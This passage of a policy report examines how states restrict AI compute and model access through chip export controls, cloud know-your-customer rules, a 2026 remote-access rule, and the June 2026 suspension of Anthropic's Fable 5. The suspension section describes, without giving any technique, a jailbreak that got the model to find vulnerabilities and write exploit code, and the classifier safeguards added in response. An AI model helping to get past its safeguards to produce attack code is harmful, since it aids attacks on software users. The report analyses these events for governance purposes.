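The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about it.

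Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can indicate which country a chip is in. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. Location checks therefore seem feasible for customers who cooperate. It is harder to build a check that also works against customers who try to defeat it, and the industry may be right to call such checks untested.

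The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures that limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 9 December both chambers still had to hold final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag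 till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

### One state's policy and an agreed rule

China never agreed to the rule that these controls enforce. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes his speech as setting the stage for the chip controls. Tang and Tran say it is unclear whether the aim now is to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops.

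The United States has never offered to end the controls if the Chinese government accepts safety reviews. When it loosened them in January 2026, it asked for a tariff, protection for American customers and checks on individual buyers, but not for any limit on AI training. The controls therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the threat of losing chips would make a government keep an AI agreement. They do show how well a group of gatekeepers can withhold chips from a large and determined state.

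By that measure, the controls have helped to preserve a large American lead, but a fixed limit would be hard to enforce with them. A treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations could fail because of a single cluster. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough compute has been smuggled for 22 clusters of 30,000 H100s, each of which could finish the forbidden run in the earlier example in 97 days. Even the low end of its range is enough compute for nine. The chips are scattered among many owners, but a government could gather enough of them for one cluster.

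Fewer chips might be smuggled under a rule that China had agreed to. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the grey market has little to fear from the Chinese police. If China joined a treaty that required every new chip to go to a monitored site, its own customs officers and police would be responsible for finding smugglers. This would help against private smugglers, but not if the government was secretly buying from them.

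Rehman notes that records of where exported chips are could later help verify a treaty, although the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such records but not require it to. A government that first encounters location checks as part of an American effort to hold it back may, however, be less willing to accept them in a treaty.

Even the present policy depends on some agreement between states. According to American Action Forum, American controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign companies could replace American suppliers. The Biden administration therefore negotiated with the allies that make important chips and machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares this effort with CoCom, the informal committee through which Western allies coordinated their export controls during the Cold War.

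Some supporters of the controls also want limits on American developers. They argue, according to Rhodium Group, that the United States can accept slower frontier development at home only if China slows down too. On this view, chip controls would give American developers time to be more cautious, though export law does not require them to use the time that way.

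## Restricting access to cloud computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia even if it was barred from buying one. American export law applies when someone ships a product or shares software or technical information, and a customer who logs in to a distant data centre receives none of these. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to its export rules, a view it confirmed in 2014.

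Chinese companies used the gap openly. Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres in Southeast Asia broke no American law by serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of one of the largest diversion investigations, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Smaller customers went through middlemen. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account that gave it access to restricted Nvidia chips.

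Limits on AI training are easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, though, because the supplier can still cut off access.

### What a cloud company can see and refuse

A cloud company knows the name on the account, the method of payment, the kind and number of chips, and the hours of use. It can also measure how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them.

A customer's bill shows the most computation they could have used for training. At top speed, 1,000 H100s can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, so a customer billed for that much can't have broken a limit of 10²⁶ operations on those chips. A customer billed for 30,000 chips over 97 days could have trained one huge model, trained fifty small ones, or used the chips to answer questions from the public. Classifiers that recognise training from power and network data can narrow down the possibilities,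 but a customer can try to disguise the work.

The company normally can't see the data, the code or the finished model. Contracts and privacy law restrict its access, and customers can encrypt much of what they store. It may also not know who the customer is, if a shell company opened the account or the customer bought through a reseller. And it sees only its own part of the work. If the customer in the example rented 3,000 chips from each of ten companies, no single company would supply enough computing to reach 10²⁶ operations, even with the chips running at top speed.

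It is technically simple for a cloud provider to turn a customer away, cap the number of chips, or suspend the account in the middle of a run. But the provider usually has no reason to do so, since a customer who rents 30,000 chips brings in a lot of revenue.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that companies renting out large amounts of compute have duties similar to those of banks, which must identify customers before opening an account and report suspicious dealings. The US government would set a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers.

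Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than a ban on selling chips. A government could allow a foreign customer a small amount of compute, refuse a large amount, and change its decision later. They also wanted other countries to adopt the scheme, since customers could otherwise move to a provider with weaker checks.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately owned them, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and another that President Biden signed in 2023. The comment period closed in April 2024, and the rule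 was still not final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian company with a data center full of Nvidia chips would not have had to identify its customers.

Checks of this kind did become compulsory in one part of the market in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made them a condition for licences to sell H200-class chips to China. The condition was meant to stop licensed buyers from passing on the chips' computing power to anyone without a licence.

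Congress has also considered changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of American technology over a network, much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House passed another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. That version had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. It is not among the three chip measures in the negotiated defence bill of December 2026, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

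### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted access without the new law by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is in China.

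*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the licence requirement applies anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. A licence is also needed if the use changes later. For example, if a data centre in Jakarta buys chips to serve Indonesian banks and then rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the change can count as a new transfer within Indonesia, even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original sale.

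"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the score that BIS also uses to decide which chips to control. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, which lowers the limit to about 330 chips. For comparison, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive 26,900,000 units a year under an exception for small orders, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The exception excluded companies from arms-embargoed countries.

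How strict a limit of 760 chips is depends on what the rule is supposed to prevent. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the size of the forbidden run in the earlier example. But they would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, in 38 days.

A customer could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of forty buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers from arms-embargoed countries. Sites that really are separate could then each serve such customers below the limit. A Chinese developer could also try to connect chips from unrelated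 providers itself, and those providers might not know that their sites had become part of a larger system.

It's less clear whether the total covers each customer from the listed countries separately or all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies" from those countries, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". If customers are counted together, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, though neither would alone.

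The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users, because BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it is hard for data centres to apply, since the same chips that rank videos could later train a language model.

Data centres that were already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Because the threat is to future chip shipments, it should work on operators that want to expand, which in a shortage means most of them, but much less on those that already have all the chips they need.

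The bureau's summary refers only to data centres overseas. The new requirement still appears not to cover renting chips inside the United States, since those chips are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case more directly.

### Five countries and a warning to the rest

A second part of the rule applies whoever the customers are. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the companies file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*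 (Stan, 2026).

BIS also closed a loophole involving chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced chip for a designer it can't vouch for must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. Designers from countries where a licence is required for such chips now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models.

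Most of this relies on a chokepoint, but BIS added some state coercion. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or lowering their status in the American export system. A government in Southeast Asia that never agreed to keep Chinese companies away from AI chips could lose trade for failing to do so.

### Objections and first reactions

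Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five, and raises the possibility that better enforcement of the existing rules would have achieved as much. The Malaysian trade figures and the missing Megaspeed chips offer some grounds for including Malaysia and Singapore, but not Brazil. The lack of published reasons also weakens the rule as a means of pressure, because a government that doesn't know why it was listed can't tell what it would have to change to be removed. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, gives the countries it lists a set of problems to fix.

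Critics also noticed that the rule was written outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that issued it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who must run the licensing system may therefore have had little say in its design.

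In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Companies had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS can say its rules do not cover some conduct and later treat that conduct as a violation, other companies have less reason to trust its current guidance.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step that would help protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Neither Moolenaar nor BIS offers those companies access in return for safety reviews.

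Singapore's ministries for trade and digital development said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Garekar reports that they were also looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson's statement that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws.

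The two governments were polite, but there was some friction between them. Singapore was already investigating whether companies had made false declarations when they bought servers, and its home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help despite repeated requests. On 16 November, the day the United States announced the rule, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the two governments had agreed to keep talking about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Two days later they agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

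Singapore, a small state that depends on trade, agreed to negotiate within days of being threatened with the loss of chips. But it had little reason to resist, since it wants the chips for its own companies and gains no strategic advantage from Chinese firms renting them.

Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where local data centres need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use their exemption, and thinks the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Exempting American companies makes some sense if they are easier to supervise, but it gives them an advantage over local rivals. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to be the limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

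### The prosecutor's email

Governments can also turn off cloud services unrelated to training AI. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The ICC had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and neither Israel nor the United States accepts its jurisdiction. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official put on the sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to people on the list without permission.

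In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many later accounts said instead that Microsoft had cut off the whole court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had not stopped serving the ICC, and a spokesperson said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

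The two versions are consistent, because Khan lost his Microsoft account as a result of the sanctions while the court as a whole kept its services. Microsoft did not explain whether its own staff or the court's had disabled the account, but the sanctions would have forbidden the company to keep serving him either way.

The measure achieved little as coercion. In July 2025 the judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant, even though the United States had by then sanctioned several of them too. Losing the email account was a small part of the pressure on Khan, who also lost access to bank accounts, so the case is weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do. But a state outside the ICC's treaty could still disrupt its prosecutor's office through a software supplier, even though 125 states had accepted a binding obligation to support the court. An agency that inspected AI training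 would run the same risk if it kept its records on American cloud services. European governments have recognized a similar risk to their own data.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate.

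On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. He did not name the unit. The review had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, and Smith said the decision did not affect its work on Israel's cybersecurity.

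Smith also said that the review had not looked at any of the customer's content. It relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. A cloud company can usually see little more than this. The records gave Microsoft enough evidence to act, but only after journalists with sources inside the military had told it where to look. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, and the company had pointed out that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

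A private company thus withdrew services from part of a state's armed forces without a court ruling or an order from any government. It did so seven weeks after the first report, about half the length of the forbidden training run. The unit may not have lost much. According to the *Guardian*, it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. A company's terms bind only its own customers, so intelligence agencies can switch to another provider.

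Microsoft might also have decided differently if its employees had not been protesting for months and the story had not embarrassed it in Europe. If a state ran a dangerous training project in secret, with no leaks or angry staff, its provider would face much less pressure.

### Making states answerable for their cloud companies

In the two Microsoft cases, the decision lay with one government and one company. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes a way to base such decisions on international law instead. It starts from due diligence, the duty of a state to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the classic case, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships in 1946. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid them, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

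The paper is mainly about "grey-zone" operations, such as influence campaigns and cyberattacks that harm a state without amounting to a use of force. Courts usually deal with these only after the damage, if at all. Cloud companies could act earlier, because the operations need computing power and the companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. Under the paper's argument, the duty in international law would remain with the state, not the companies, and the state would meet it by regulating the companies on its territory.

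How much a state had to require of cloud providers would depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the state knew, how much control it had over the infrastructure, what means were reasonably available, and how much leverage the provider had over the customer. A small hosting firm might only have to keep records, while a company renting out tens of thousands of AI chips might have to verify who its customers are, report certain kinds of work, and suspend an account when there was good evidence of danger.

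If a developer in one country rents 30,000 chips in another and starts an unreviewed training run, the host government can currently say that it knew nothing and had no duty to ask. Under a due-diligence rule, it could be in breach because it never required its cloud companies to find out. Unlike an export control, the rule would also apply to the United States, which would have to supervise its own cloud companies for the benefit of other countries.

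The case for applying the duty of due diligence is weaker when nobody has been harmed yet. Mines in a shipping lane obviously endanger passing ships, but governments disagree about whether a large training run endangers anyone. A treaty could settle that by listing which runs count as dangerous and which checks each member must require. Without one, a government could claim that its light regulation satisfied due diligence.

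States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence applies online. France, Germany and Japan, among others, treat it as binding law in cyberspace. Israel has rejected that view, and the United States has accepted only a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. The United States, which has the largest cloud companies, is therefore among the states least willing to accept a legal duty to police them for others.

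## Restricting access to AI models

Unlike most companies that rent out chips, a developer that runs its own model can see what customers do with it, because every request and answer passes through its servers. As long as the model stays on those servers, the developer has more ways to restrict a customer than a chipmaker or cloud company has.

### What a developer can control

Before giving a customer an account, a developer can ask for a name, a means of payment and, from a business, proof of who owns it. It can also refuse customers from particular countries and give different customers different versions of one model. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a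 small group of partners that defend software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past them will usually still find nothing harmful. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past such safeguards.

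Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A foreign government's laboratory would be very unlikely to send its secrets to an American company on those terms.

A developer can also end service immediately, for one customer or for everyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026 in response to a US government order.

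### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the findings, and a 24-hour scramble followed.

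At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

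*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said it could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

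Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public began to regain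 access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

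*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities lend some support to the second ground, but the department had never used that ground to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

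Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. For years, official opinions had suggested that it does not. In its opinion on rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) also said that a provider did not have to ask its customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a case closer to access to an AI model, because its customers use a program on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found that this did not count as exporting software, but said that technology might be exported in the process.

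According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a 2011 opinion held that a foreign employee does not receive an export of customers' data just by maintaining a cloud company's servers, but may need a licence to handle other controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign engineers therefore had less protection than its foreign customers.

The answer may depend on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) from its answers and from access to the running model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines answers and access more closely.

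| What the government might control | Why it could count as an export | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so the control would reach only staff who handle them |
| Dangerous answers | They may contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools, and users receive them | Lutnick named no particular answers or tools |
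| Any use of the model | A user could train a rival model on its answers | The bureau has said that merely potential access to a technology does not release it |

The government's best argument for treating use of a model as export rests on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison helps Anthropic but isn't conclusive, because someone who distils a model can gain much of its value without reconstructing it exactly.

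No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government could issue a similar one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to annul the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

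### Speed, precision and concessions

The order took effect within hours. Restoring service took longer than cutting it off, partly because customers also use Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

The order went far beyond the danger Lutnick cited, which came from military intelligence services in a few countries. It barred all foreigners and in practice cut off Americans as well. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for two weeks. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have kept the company's foreign engineers away from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have been needed to fix the problem.

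Narrower measures were technically possible. A developer can block one kind of request far more easily than it can sort users by citizenship, since a foreigner living in Ohio may have an American address and bank card. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Rasser blames the lack of any standard process for judging such risks and proposes a new agency that could impose proportionate remedies.

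Anthropic did make concessions. Lutnick wrote in his final letter, which Reuters saw, that he had lifted the controls because the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

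In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic says it will give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The new classifier is the clearest change that followed the order, and by Sacks's account it was roughly what the government had asked for at the start.

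The Anthropic order may also have influenced OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 to only about twenty vetted organisations. According to the Substack newsletter okhodjaev, Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from other agencies. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, and the White House said the company had not needed permission. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as an implicit threat to every developer of advanced models. That is plausible, but officials were also pressing OpenAI directly, so it is unclear how much the order influenced the company.

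The June case comes close to a natural experiment because the cut-off was sudden and had a clear beginning and end. But it tested a government's power over a company subject to its own laws. The United States asked nothing of any foreign government, and eighteen days was too short to show whether foreign developers would slow down without the models. The case is strong evidence that a state can make such a company close an API quickly, but it provides no evidence that closing one makes another state obey a rule.

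### Companies' own country and ownership bans

Some developers exclude customers in certain countries without being ordered to. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it offers its API and may suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the list. In mid-2024 OpenAI began enforcing this restriction more strictly against traffic from those countries. Okhodjaev notes that OpenAI did not remove any country from the list at that time, although many people describe the change that way. The customers it blocked had already been breaking its terms, so the ban had been fairly weak until then. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, quickly offered those customers free credits to switch to their own models.

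A ban based on location doesn't stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its restrictions to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, the ban affected substantial use of its models, though the figure doesn't show what the affected customers did next.

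The evidence that such bans stop determined users is weak. Restricted users find other ways to reach the models. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign developers such as DeepSeek extracting its models' abilities by querying them systematically. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of breaching its terms in more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could at least notice the pattern because it sees the requests.

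There is even less evidence that the bans improve anyone's conduct. A Chinese-owned company can't regain access to Claude by accepting a safety review, because Anthropic excludes it based on its ownership. This is an extreme form of the assurance problem. The bans may still protect a developer's technology or keep a powerful tool from a military the developer distrusts, but neither enforces an international rule.

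### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these powers depend on the developer keeping the only copies of the model. Once it publishes the weights, people can use the model without an account, and the developer cannot monitor their requests for misuse. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and users can train the safeguards out of the old one. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in under three weeks, but a developer that discovers a similar jailbreak in an open-weight model cannot add a classifier to copies that other people hold.

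Once an open-weight model has been copied, deleting the original files would not help, because the copies are identical. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Hardware might be a chokepoint for open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 chips, more than most people own. Many users therefore send their requests to a company that runs the model for them, and that company can refuse a customer just as OpenAI can. But any other company may run the same model, so a customer refused by one host can go to another. A customer who rents 13 chips to run the model independently is also far below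 the limit of about 760 chips in the American rule on remote access.

Governments could try to stop developers from publishing dangerous model weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that U.S. Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. American export rules also exempt widely published software, and Chinese developers can publish their weights regardless of American law.

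Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights. Such a requirement would affect future models more than those already in circulation.

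Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that cutting off access makes the problem worse by driving users to open-weight models. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but Z.ai must have been preparing the model for much longer.

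They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its leading models in 2026. But these models were also cheap and improving quickly, and OpenRouter's customers readily switch models, so the figures don't show that access restrictions made the substitutes popular.

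### How long control of the newest models is useful

Supporters of access control can reply that the newest models matter most. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. While that remains true, an attacker who wants those abilities has to get them from Anthropic. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report, but that doesn't mean it could match everything Mythos 5 can do.

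However, open-weight models are probably only some months behind the best models, so API control covers only the abilities that the best models have gained in those months. Just Security argues more generally that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI while developers worldwide publish and adapt open-weight models.

The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. In cybersecurity the benefit can last, because once defenders have used the best model to find and repair a flaw, an attacker who gets an equally good model six months later can no longer use it. This is why Mythos 5 went to defenders first, and why cutting them off in June was harmful. A six-month delay does less against a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since nobody can repair the human body the way a programmer repairs software. Defenders would have to use the time to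 build other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Restricting access may also lengthen the lead if rivals catch up partly by distilling American models. It's hard to say by how much, because nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation helps them.

API control seems best suited to rules about how people use models. If states agreed to stop criminals from using AI to attack hospitals, for example, developers could block many of the requests and report the customers. API control is poorly suited to enforcing a limit on training, because the states that depend most on foreign APIs are generally those least able to train a frontier model. A state that can start a training run of 10²⁶ operations probably has capable models of its own, and can download others.

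## How states respond to being cut off

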